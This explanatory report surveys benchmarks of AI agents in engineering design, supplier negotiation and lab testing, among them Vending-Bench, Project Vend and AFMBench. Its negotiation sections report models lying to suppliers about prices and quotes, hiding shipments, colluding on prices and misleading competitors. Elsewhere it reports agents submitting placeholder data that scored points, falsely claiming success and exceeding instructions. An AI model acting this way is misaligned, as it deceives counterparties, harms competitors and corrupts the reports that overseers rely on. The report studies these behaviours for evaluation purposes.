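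The design choices in a cooling system affect each other in a similar way. In another PLE task, the agent chooses a cooling tower, pumps and pipes to minimise their cost over 25 years. Narrower pipes are cheaper to buy, but at the same flow, the pressure lost to friction is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth power of the diameter, so a 150 mm pipe loses about four times as much pressure as a 200 mm one. Narrower pipes therefore need a stronger pump, which uses more electricity. If the pump can't maintain the flow, the tower won't remove enough heat.

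郑 suggests that agents record which results depend on which dimensions, so that a change triggers only the checks it affects. Engineers manage revisions similarly, and the idea seems sensible, but Han and colleagues didn't test it. They also don't report how many of the failures came from coupled requirements. Some may have had simpler causes, such as a number copied from an outdated drawing.

Scores on repeated attempts at the same task also vary widely. Han and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 three times on each task in each of seven agent programs. The best and worst of the three scores differed by 15.4 points on average, and by at least 30 points in 105 of the 595 combinations of task and program. The average over all tasks varied much less, from 49.3% to 52.0% in Claude Code, so the benchmark can compare agents well enough, but a client who commissions one design could get a result far from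 the average.

The client could ask for several designs and keep the best, if someone can identify it. In *OWE-Bench*, choosing the best of eight attempts after grading adds about 14 to 18 points for the strongest models. An agent that chooses by its own test results gets only about half of that gain.

### Passing a design from one program to another

The tasks in EngiWorld, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, require professional software for jobs such as mechanical design, simulation, machining, building models and circuit boards. Except on optimisation tasks, the score is a product of checks:

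$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k,$$

where each $\phi_k$ is 1 if the design passes check $k$ and 0 if it fails. One hole in the wrong place makes the whole score zero, whereas PLE's formula would still give credit for the other constraints. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. On the optimisation tasks, which have gated scores, 169 of 231 attempts scored zero, mostly because the designs were infeasible.

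Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. Gao and colleagues also examined why the attempts failed.

Every model did better when it worked through typed commands and scripts than when it looked at the screen and used a mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 48.6 by command line and 40.5 on screen, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 and 2.0. An agent can build a part with a short script, whereas on screen it has to find each menu, click, wait and look again. On-screen attempts were allowed twice as many steps for most tasks, yet 55% of their failures ended at the step limit, compared with 36% by command line. The two sets of tasks weren't the same, so the gap is only a rough measure of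 the interface's effect.

The strongest models more often failed because they stopped too early. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete in 87% of its failures, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.7 cubic millimetres of plastic in a screw hole where at most 0.1 was allowed. Gemini 3.7 Flash cut a channel into the wrong face of a lid. A picture of the finished part may not help much with such errors. Gao and colleagues found that an agent can use a picture to compare the shape with a drawing, but not to confirm an exact depth or angle. The agent has to measure the model of the part to confirm those.

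Agents hardly ever succeeded when they had to carry a design through several programs. Only 6 of 168 attempts did, or 3.6%. In a typical task, one program supplies the dimensions of a circuit board, another builds a case around it, a third assembles the two and checks the clearances, and a fourth produces a picture for review. Gao and colleagues describe four failures in detail:

- A drawing lost its scale on the way into the next program. The agent corrected the units, but the program crashed, the agent imported the drawing again and the error came back. The attempt ran out of steps.
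- An agent named a column in a table of board dimensions differently from the instructions, so the grader couldn't read the diameter of a mounting hole.
- An agent applied a load as a pressure of 11.111 megapascals to a surface of 90 square millimetres. This amounts to the correct 1,000 newtons, but the task required a force or a displacement.
- An agent meant to edit some text, but selected and deleted everything in the drawing.

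In the second and third of these cases, the attempt broke a rule about the form of the work before anyone knew whether the design was good. Another attempt failed because its log of the programs it had used was 478 bytes, below the 500-byte minimum.

Four tasks have a second version that lets the agent choose its own software and asks for one finished 3D file instead of 18 files. All 28 attempts at the original versions failed, while 13 of 28 attempts at the freer version succeeded. The 3.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can design a case that fits a circuit board. It is better evidence about how well they handle handovers, although the comparison can't separate the effect of prescribing the programs from the effect of requiring extra files. Some of the file requirements matter in practice, since a colleague whose program expects a certain column name couldn't use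 a table without it. Others don't, since nobody would reject a good case because a log is 22 bytes too short.

### Files that open and run but still fail

A shape with the right dimensions may be of little use if nobody can edit it. If the logger's supplier substitutes a longer cell, an engineer should be able to lengthen the cavity without redrawing the case. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 200 tasks in the CAD program FreeCAD, checking the saved project, including the sketches and constraints used to make the part. The best of seven agents, which used GPT-5.4 and worked on screen, succeeded on 17.5% of the tasks, compared with 87% for one human expert. All seven agents scored zero on machining, stress simulation and technical drawings, although these categories have only 20 tasks between them, and the models are now old.

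Dong and colleagues also let the models work from the command line on 50 of the tasks. Of 350 attempts, 30 succeeded and 142 failed because the project had the wrong structure. The researchers explain that the models built the parts by script, which left engineers unable to edit the earlier steps. A benchmark that mainly checks the finished geometry may therefore overstate how useful command-line agents are to engineers who have to revise the parts later.

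Simulation models can also run without doing what the specification requires. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 models in Simulink, a program in which engineers connect blocks to represent a machine or process. One task is to model an electric car's drive, which recovers energy when the car brakes. The model has to calculate the car's speed from the motor's force and the car's mass, so an agent can't play back a plausible speed curve instead.

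The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, delivered a file in 95% of attempts, a file that ran in 86%, and one with the required parts and connections in 77%, but its average score for meeting the specification was 42.9 out of 100. The experts' models averaged 96, so the requirements were achievable. Resemblance to the experts' models was a poor guide to quality. Seven of the 39 models that closely resembled the experts' version scored zero, while another model with a very different structure scored 85.

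Zhang and colleagues then took ten tasks on which this system had done well and stopped it from running simulations, though it could still build and compile the models. Its average score fell from 78 to 8. Because they had picked tasks on which it had succeeded, some decline was likely, but chance can hardly explain a fall of 70 points. The agent evidently relied on seeing how its model behaved and correcting it, as a human designer would.

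An agent that tests its own work may still choose conditions that are too easy. In *OWE-Bench*, agents design an electric aircraft without access to the simulator that grades it. They can measure parts, write their own models of the physics and make a few practice flights. The grader then flies the aircraft 34 times in different winds and with small variations in how it is built. Of 112 designs from 14 models, only one, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the level the benchmark's makers set for a full score.

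Another task asks for a procedure that sizes the parts of concrete buildings. The grader applies it to ten buildings of 6 to 20 storeys that the agent hasn't seen, and gives credit for low cost only if a building passes the structural checks. Across the benchmark's tasks, more than half of which are in software or machine learning, models scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on cases they could test, and overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. If the same held for the logger, the design could pass all the agent's own checks and still do worse in the freezer than the agent expected.

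### Comparison with engineers' hours and costs

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with the engineers who originally did the work. It uses eight completed projects from building engineers, including a model of a heat pump, a forecast of a building's occupancy and a plan for shifting its electricity use. Five of the eight concern operating buildings, so they are only partly design work. Agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent's attempt took nine minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while the engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours per project.

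These figures overstate the performance of both the engineers and the agents. Jiang and colleagues accepted a project only if the engineer's result passed the grading script, which guaranteed the engineers a 100% success rate. The agents worked from much clearer requests than the engineers had first written. With the original requests, agents averaged 27 points and succeeded in 5% of attempts. With the clearer ones, they averaged 75 points and succeeded in 76%. Many of the failures with the original requests were reasonable work in the wrong form, such as one combined file where the grader expected seven daily ones.

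The engineers needed a median of 65 minutes to clarify a request with a language model's help. The agents were much faster even with that time included, but the comparison leaves out the time needed to check the agents' work.

Advice on how to do the job helped less than clear requirements. When Jiang and colleagues added the engineers' tips and methods, the average score fell from 77 to 74. On the heat pump task, agents given this advice followed the engineer's method in 15 of 18 attempts and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven other attempts, agents examined the errors in their model more closely, found that the pump behaved differently in cold weather, which the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

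The nine-minute figure may underestimate how long it takes to check the work. On a task that required weather data from the internet, some agents had no network connection. In nine attempts, agents filled the files with placeholder values in the correct format, and the grading script gave these attempts 50 points out of 100.

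## Negotiating with suppliers and buying parts

Once the logger's parts list is final, the buyer starts by sending possible suppliers a request for quotation, which says what the company needs and asks for prices. For the temperature sensor, it would give the part number, quantity, accuracy needed at −20 °C, any substitutes the designer would accept and the latest useful delivery date. If the request leaves out the accuracy, one supplier may quote for a cheaper grade of sensor than the others, and the buyer can't compare the quotes.

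The buyer then checks that each supplier exists and can deliver, for instance by looking for it on the manufacturer's list of authorised distributors or by ordering a few samples. When comparing offers, the buyer adds the cost of freight, duty, surplus parts and delays to the price. The two sides then bargain over price, minimum order, lead time and terms, such as whether the company pays in advance or 30 days after delivery. Buyers usually have a spending limit and need someone's approval to go above it. After placing the order, the buyer has to chase late deliveries, count what arrives and send back anything that is wrong.

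### Two quotes for 1,000 sensors

Suppose supplier A asks $2.10 per sensor, with a minimum order of 3,000 and delivery in four weeks. Supplier B asks $2.60, with a minimum of 1,000 and delivery in ten weeks. Each week of delay costs the company $500, and surplus sensors are worthless to it. B delivers six weeks later than A, so the total costs are

$$\text{A: } 3000 \times \$2.10 = \$6{,}300 \qquad \text{B: } 1000 \times \$2.60 + 6 \times \$500 = \$5{,}600.$$

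B is the better choice, although its price per sensor is 24% higher. But the answer depends on the cost of delay. The two offers cost the same when a week of delay costs

$$\frac{\$6{,}300 - \$2{,}600}{6} \approx \$617,$$

and above that figure A wins. The buyer has to get the cost of delay from somebody who knows the project, because it isn't in either quote.

Bargaining can also change which supplier is cheaper. If A lowers its minimum order to 2,000 sensors, the order costs $4,200, which is $1,400 less than buying from B. A 10% discount on 3,000 sensors would save only $630 and leave B slightly cheaper. An agent that negotiates only the price per sensor would miss the most valuable concession.

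A negotiator's best alternative is the best option they have if the talks fail. It determines their reservation price, the worst price they would accept rather than take that alternative. When the buyer negotiates with B, the best alternative is A's original offer of $6,300. Buying from B also adds $3,000 in delay costs, which leaves $3,300 for 1,000 sensors, so the buyer's reservation price is $3.30 per sensor. Suppose B's reservation price, which it keeps private, is $2.30. Any price between $2.30 and $3.30 is then better for both sides than no deal. This range is the zone of agreement, and it gives the two sides a surplus of $1 per sensor to divide.

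If A agrees to a minimum order of 2,000, the buyer's best alternative costs $4,200, and the buyer's reservation price with B falls to $1.20. That is below B's lowest price, so there is no zone of agreement. The buyer should turn B down unless B can deliver sooner.

### How tests grade a negotiation

The simplest score is the amount of money the agent saves or earns. It's easy to compute, but if the agent also runs a business, its earnings depend on many things besides bargaining. An evaluator who wants to measure the bargaining alone can calculate the buyer's share of the surplus,

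$$\text{share} = \frac{R_b - p}{R_b - R_s},$$

where $p$ is the agreed price and $R_b$ and $R_s$ are the reservation prices of the buyer and the seller. At $2.60 per sensor, the buyer gets 70% of the surplus. This score requires both reservation prices, which an evaluator rarely knows unless they are invented.

An evaluator can also count closed deals, but this gives an agent that pays $3.30 the same score as one that pays $2.30, and gives no credit to an agent that rightly turns B down. A separate check can establish whether the agent stayed within its budget and told the truth. That check must define truthfulness carefully, since an agent could tell B that a competitor has quoted $2.10 without mentioning the minimum of 3,000.

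In a simulated negotiation, the supplier is often another language model with instructions such as the lowest price it can accept. This model may be too easy an opponent, because developers train models to be helpful, and it may reveal its instructions or give in to a polite request that a salesperson would refuse. It may also be unable to check a claim by phoning a competitor. A supplier that follows a fixed script is harder to persuade, but it can't respond sensibly to an offer its author didn't foresee, such as payment in advance for a smaller minimum order.

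### Asking a customer what to quote for

The request for quotation, which comes before bargaining, is easier to test. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a benchmark of design work, includes a request-for-quotation trial in which the agent acts for the supplier. A customer sends a vague request, and the agent has to find out what the job involves. The 40 invented scenarios include retouching photographs for hotel listings and making a poster for the opening of a ski season.

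Each scenario has seven pieces of information, four of them critical, and the simulated customer gives at most eight replies. Pan and Wang wrote the answers in advance, and the customer gives each one only when the agent asks the right question. To succeed, the agent must obtain at least 80% of the information missing from the first message, including everything critical. If all seven pieces are missing, it needs six.

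Of the 39 scenarios that both agents completed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 34. The difference means little, because Claude did slightly better on the first 20 and Astra on the other 19. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of the first 20.

In three of its failures, Claude did not establish the specifications of the finished files. It repeated questions, asked about several things at once or stopped early, and in some cases the program that matched questions to answers may have been at fault. A human customer would probably answer two questions in one e-mail, so the trial may understate what the agents can do. Pan and Wang didn't have the agents do the jobs after asking about them, so it is unknown whether better questions led to better designs. The trial also involves no bargaining, because the customer never objects to a price.

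### A simulated year of buying and selling

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, has made supplier negotiation part of a longer task in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers by searching the internet, orders from them by e-mail, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sells them. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

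After its experience with real vending machines, Andon Labs made the suppliers harder to deal with than in the first version of the benchmark. Some quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, attracting the buyer with one offer and then supplying a worse one. Even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, and a reliable supplier may go out of business, so an agent needs a backup. The test therefore covers most of a buyer's procedure, except that nobody has to approve a large order and the goods don't have to meet a technical specification. Specifications matter more for the logger, because a sensor with the wrong connections could stop production, while cola delivered in place of lemonade will still sell.

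The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The table gives results up to September 2026 and Andon Labs' findings on each model's honesty toward suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the Andon Labs finding about Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
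| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied, and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied about prices and agreed terms |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited true prices |

The averages come from five or six runs per model, and the balances vary a good deal. Andon Labs gives Claude Opus 5 a margin of about $2,100 either way, so its lead over Grok 4.7 could easily be luck. Progress has still been fast, since the earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35. A year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in model fees, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

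According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices. Some negotiate persistently, and others look for a cheaper supplier. The final balance doesn't distinguish between these approaches, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether an agent could bargain with the only company that makes a part.

Weaker models made mistakes that a buyer's routine checks would prevent. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. In one run it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. GPT-5.1's successors have much higher scores.

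### When lying lowers the price

The stronger models often got better prices by deceiving their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. Thirteen steps later, it falsely told a different supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which cut the cost of each soda by 26%.

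In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from this distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45.

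Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a sensible way to separate lies from mistakes, but it will miss some lies because a model doesn't always write down its reasons. An evaluator could apply the same test to the logger purchase by comparing every price in the agent's e-mails with the quotes it had received.

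These lies work partly because the suppliers are simulated. If an agent falsely told supplier B that it had an offer of $2.30 for 1,000 sensors, a real salesperson might ask to see the quote, or know that nobody sells the sensor at that price. The company could also lose a supplier it needs next year if the supplier found out. Vending-Bench ends after one simulated year, so the agent can keep the money without facing that later loss. Andon Labs also tells the agents in their instructions that it will judge them solely on their bank balance, so the score gives them no reason to be honest. The cheating on graded tasks described earlier has a similar cause, although here the supplier would bear part of the loss.

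Honesty doesn't always reduce an agent's profit. Andon Labs' founder Lukas Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit, but GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse. Comparing different models can't show whether honesty lowers profit, because they differ in much more than honesty. A fairer test would run the same model with the same suppliers twice, once with a penalty for every false statement and once without.

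An improvement in one model may also not carry over to the next. Within two weeks, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models' deception and reported that its reasoning included excuses for it. A company that checks an agent for honesty would therefore have to repeat the check after each update.

### Agents that deal with each other

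In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade and exchange messages, but each gets its own score. In four games among three models, GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three made less than they had on their own, as expected when they compete for customers.

Agents in these games also used purchasing advice to harm competitors. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 directed its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. When competitors were desperate for stock and had only poor alternatives, it sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup. A buyer's agent should therefore check a supplier recommendation from another company's agent as carefully as it would check a quote.

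Agreements between the agents were also unreliable. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games but also broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Claude Opus 5 once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, yet later moved toward similar coordination. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers, which a test for collusion alone would have missed.

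### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, a test with real customers and suppliers. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic staff, who talked it into steep discounts. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that Claudius sold engraved tungsten cubes, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and at first lost money.

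By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in use, with six different models and more than 500 customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, before costs.

Anthropic suspected that Claudius had failed in the first phase because it lacked good tools. For the second phase, it added a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, improved the inventory records and web search, and added a second agent as chief executive. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Anthropic then advertised that Claudius made a profit every week. This is a developer's claim about its own model, and it doesn't show which change helped, because Anthropic changed several things at once, including the model.

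The improvements didn't protect Claudius from people who set out to manipulate it. Staff at the Wall Street Journal tested a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. One agent ran it and another acted as chief executive. Starting with $1,000, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists also persuaded Claudius to give all its products away.

A second agent is evidently not a reliable control if people can persuade it too. Building the limits into the payment and pricing software would be safer. For the logger, the software could block any sensor order above $5,600, the cost of the better offer including the delay, until a person approves it. This wouldn't stop the agent from paying $5,000 for sensors it could have had for $4,200, but it would limit the overspending.

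### An agent in charge of a shop

The third phase began in April 2026, when Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card. Luna chooses and orders the stock, sets the prices and manages the human employees.

News reports disagree on how much money the shop has lost. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on the New York Times, put the loss at $62,000 after four months. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, with revenue and model fees of about $20,000 each. If that is right, Luna spent nearly $60,000 in five months, of which rent and model fees would account for $57,500, leaving almost nothing for wages and stock. Either Andon Labs paid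 some of the bills from other funds, or someone confused the amount lost with the amount left.

The shop has lost money by either account, but this doesn't show that Luna is a bad buyer. Five months' rent is $37,500, so the shop would have lost money even if all its stock had been free.

Luna's individual decisions are more informative. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna repeatedly over-ordered candles and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop doesn't sell tea. According to etailment, an employee said that much of the stock comes from Amazon. Shops usually buy from wholesalers, which charge less than retailers, so Luna may have passed up the chance to negotiate. It also set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

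Luna gives in easily to the people it manages. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app where it has no account. A purchasing agent with the same habits might accept a supplier's first price or promise a payment it couldn't make. However, an agent may treat employees more generously than suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 haggled hard in the simulation, and there is no comparable record from the shop of Luna's negotiations with wholesalers.

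Andon Labs has since begun a test in which agents think up businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. By 5 December 2026, eight of the businesses listed by Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had made 11 sales between them, and each had lost money. A service that prints funeral programmes had lost the most, $503. These losses don't contradict the high balances in Vending-Bench, because the businesses first have to find customers, whereas a simulated vending machine has them from the start.

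## Testing materials and reporting what the results support

A designer who wants to know whether the logger's case will crack in a freezer has to find out how strong the plastic is at −20 °C. The usual method is a tensile test, in which a technician pulls a bar of the plastic until it breaks.

The technician first chooses a standard, usually ISO 527 or ASTM D638 for plastics. It sets the shape of the bar and the speed of the pull, so engineers can compare results from different laboratories. The bars are wide at the ends, where the machine grips them, and narrow in the middle, where they should break. Some plastics soften as they absorb water, so the technician conditions the bars by keeping them at a set temperature and humidity until they stop changing. The technician then cools the bars in a cold chamber until they are at −20 °C all the way through.

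The technician also calibrates the machine, checking the force reading against known loads and the stretch reading against known lengths. Readings can drift even on a calibrated machine. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a precaution for hardness tests that press a diamond tip into a surface. The tester waits until the reading drifts by less than 0.05 nanometres per second, then subtracts the remaining drift.

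During the pull, the machine records force and stretch. Stress is the force divided by the bar's original cross-section, and strain is the stretch divided by the original length:

$$\sigma = \frac{F}{A_0} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\Delta L}{L_0}.$$

A bar 10 mm wide and 4 mm thick has a cross-section of 40 mm², so a force of 1,600 newtons produces a stress of 40 megapascals (MPa). The modulus, a measure of stiffness, is the slope of the early, nearly straight part of the stress-strain curve. If the stress rises by 4.8 MPa while the strain rises by 0.002, the modulus is 2,400 MPa. The yield strength is the stress at which the bar starts to deform permanently. A cold plastic may break before it yields, in which case the technician reports the stress at break.

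Some runs don't count, for instance because the bar slipped or broke inside the grips. The technician should write down the grounds for rejecting a run before the first pull, because afterward it's tempting to find fault with a low result. *Synergistic doping of the grain interior and grain boundary alters deformation mechanisms* (2026) sensibly excludes hardness tests on nickel alloys only for a clear measurement artefact, never for an unusual value alone.

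### What five bars can show about 1,000 cases

Suppose five bars break at 37.2, 39.0, 40.4, 41.0 and 42.4 MPa. The average is 40 MPa and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 2 MPa. A simulation of a falling crate puts the highest stress in the case at 34 MPa. If an agent reports only the average, the designer will think the plastic is 18% stronger than it needs to be. But about half the cases will be weaker than average, and the designer needs to know how weak the weakest might be.

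A tolerance bound is a strength that a chosen share of parts exceeds, at a chosen level of confidence. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* (2005) describes how to calculate one. If strengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the bound is

$$L = \bar{x} - k s,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average, $s$ is the standard deviation and $k$ comes from a table. For 90% of parts at 95% confidence, the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a $k$ of 3.407 for five specimens and 2.355 for ten. The bounds are therefore

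$$40 - 3.407 \times 2 \approx 33.2\ \text{MPa} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 40 - 2.355 \times 2 \approx 35.3\ \text{MPa}.$$

So five bars don't support the claim that at least 90% of cases can take 34 MPa, but ten bars with the same average and spread would. The bound is higher with ten bars because they give a better estimate of the average and spread, not because the plastic is stronger. If the designer knew both exactly, the bound would be 37.4 MPa.

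| Bars tested | Strength that 90% of parts exceed | Strength that 99% of parts exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.2 MPa | 28.5 MPa |
| 10 | 35.3 MPa | 32.0 MPa |

The last column matters because a 90% bound still allows 100 of the 1,000 cases to be weaker. A customer who will accept only ten weak cases needs a stronger plastic, a thicker wall or many more tests.

An agent can mislead the designer even if it reports a margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 40 ± 2.5 MPa, entirely above 34 MPa, but it describes the average, not individual bars. Discarding the 37.2 MPa bar as an outlier would be worse. The average would rise to 40.7 MPa, the standard deviation would fall to 1.4 MPa and the bound would rise to 34.8 MPa, so the design would appear safe on the basis of less evidence.

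The calculation also depends on assumptions that the agent should report. It assumes that the bars' strengths follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the technician can use the strength of the weakest bar as the bound, but must test 29 bars to be 95% confident that at least 90% of bars exceed it. The calculation also assumes that the bars resemble the cases, but a case may be weaker than any bar where two streams of molten plastic meet in the mould. Finally, it assumes that the force reading is accurate. If the reading is 1% too high, every result is 0.4 MPa too high, and testing more bars won't reveal the error.

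### Four abilities behind one score

An agent in charge of such tests would have to plan them, operate the machine, interpret the curves and decide what to test next. A laboratory can't tell from a single overall score which of these tasks it could safely hand over.

AFMBench has this weakness, although it tested agents on a real instrument. For *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) built an agent called AILA to run an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine tip over a surface to measure its height and friction. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and 66 of them use the part of AILA that controls the microscope. Four language models, now long out of date, each attempted every task three times and passed a task only if all three attempts succeeded.

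The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 65% of the tasks. Of its 300 attempts, 21.7% failed because of faulty code, 5.7% because it didn't follow instructions, and 1.6% because it chose the wrong tool or subagent. The instruction failures are the most worrying for microscope owners. In one, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the tiny arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. Mandal and colleagues call such behaviour sleepwalking. They withheld the documentation for laser alignment and some calibrations from AILA to leave those tasks to trained people, so the 65% doesn't cover everything an operator does.

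Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outscored the other models on written questions about materials science, but it failed 51.6% of its attempts, most often because it passed the work to the wrong subagent. Knowledge of materials helps with planning a test, but it poorly predicted whether a model could run one.

### Running the instrument

Later work scores some of these abilities separately. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), Cai, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt 37 real physics experiments as virtual instruments, which mostly replay recorded measurements. Ten combinations of model and agent software attempted each experiment five times without human help. The agents met between 70% and 83% of the criteria for taking measurements, but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the marks they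 lost.

These instruments respond to typed commands, don't reproduce drift, and don't require anyone to clamp a sample. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 35 simulated school-style experiments in which the agent moves a robot arm and reads the instruments through cameras. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of them.

The team then took over parts of the work in five of the experiments, including one that measured how a spring stretches under load. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20% of its runs on its own, and giving it a written method did not change that rate. When software carried out every physical operation for it, the rate rose to 90%. The same help raised Kimi K3's rate from 0% to 70%. On a larger set of experiments, both models computed the right answer at least 96% of the time when they were given the readings as text.

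Cai and colleagues found that analysis was the main weakness, whereas in EmbodiedLab it was physical handling. The results are compatible because a virtual instrument requires no physical handling. In a tensile test, an agent could probably start the machine and record the curve through software, but the simulated robots failed at the kind of handling needed to clamp a cold bar straight in the grips. A laboratory might therefore keep a technician to clamp the bar, which would leave analysis as the main concern.

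Real instruments also change in ways that nobody can see directly. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents repair the tip of a microscope that can show single atoms. An operator can't see the end of the tip and has to judge its condition from the images it produces. To repair the tip, an agent taps it on the sample or sends a voltage pulse through it, but either action may make it sharper or blunter. In one run, an agent used the same pulse twice, and the tip got worse the first time and better the second.

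A human expert first taught the agents the job. In a trial run after the training, the operator still had to send two messages. In two later runs, the agents needed no messages after the opening instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes, and Claude Opus 5 repaired another in 116 minutes despite a jammed positioning motor, which the instructions had mentioned. An expert confirmed both repairs from the images. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed with the same instructions and the same jam.

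The agents had more trouble with problems that nobody had told them about:

- The operator bent a tip on purpose. The agent at first reported success, which the operator rejected. It later gave up without recognising that the tip was bent, although the operator couldn't get a good image with that tip either.
- When the motor first jammed, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto glue, and it ordered longer moves. After the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, commands for 6,000 steps moved the tip by only about 6.5 nanometres.
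- In another run, the agent found no clean surface in 222 minutes. The operator turned the sample holder by hand, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes.

A similar error can occur in a tensile test. If the bar slips, the grips move further apart than the bar stretches, so an agent that calculates strain from the motor's movement will underestimate the plastic's stiffness. A gauge attached to the bar avoids this.

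### Interpreting the data

Cai and colleagues also gave nine of their ten agent set-ups clean data files, so the agents only had to analyse them. Claude Opus 4.6 then met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3 Codex met 81%, up from 44%. Much of the weakness therefore came from having to measure and analyse in one long session. Part of the gain may also have come from the cleaner data, since the agents' own measurements could be incomplete or wrong.

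A laboratory could try to get the same benefit by passing the data to a fresh agent. But that agent would know that the third bar had slipped, for example, only if the first agent had recorded it. The record can also be wrong. *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents that process X-ray data, warns that a network gateway can silently drop an agent's command. The agent may then report the result of a measurement that never ran, so an evaluator should compare the report with the instrument's log.

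Sometimes the agent is right not to give a number. If all five bars slipped in the grips, for example, the agent should report that the test did not measure the plastic's strength. A benchmark that gives marks only for numbers would penalise that answer.

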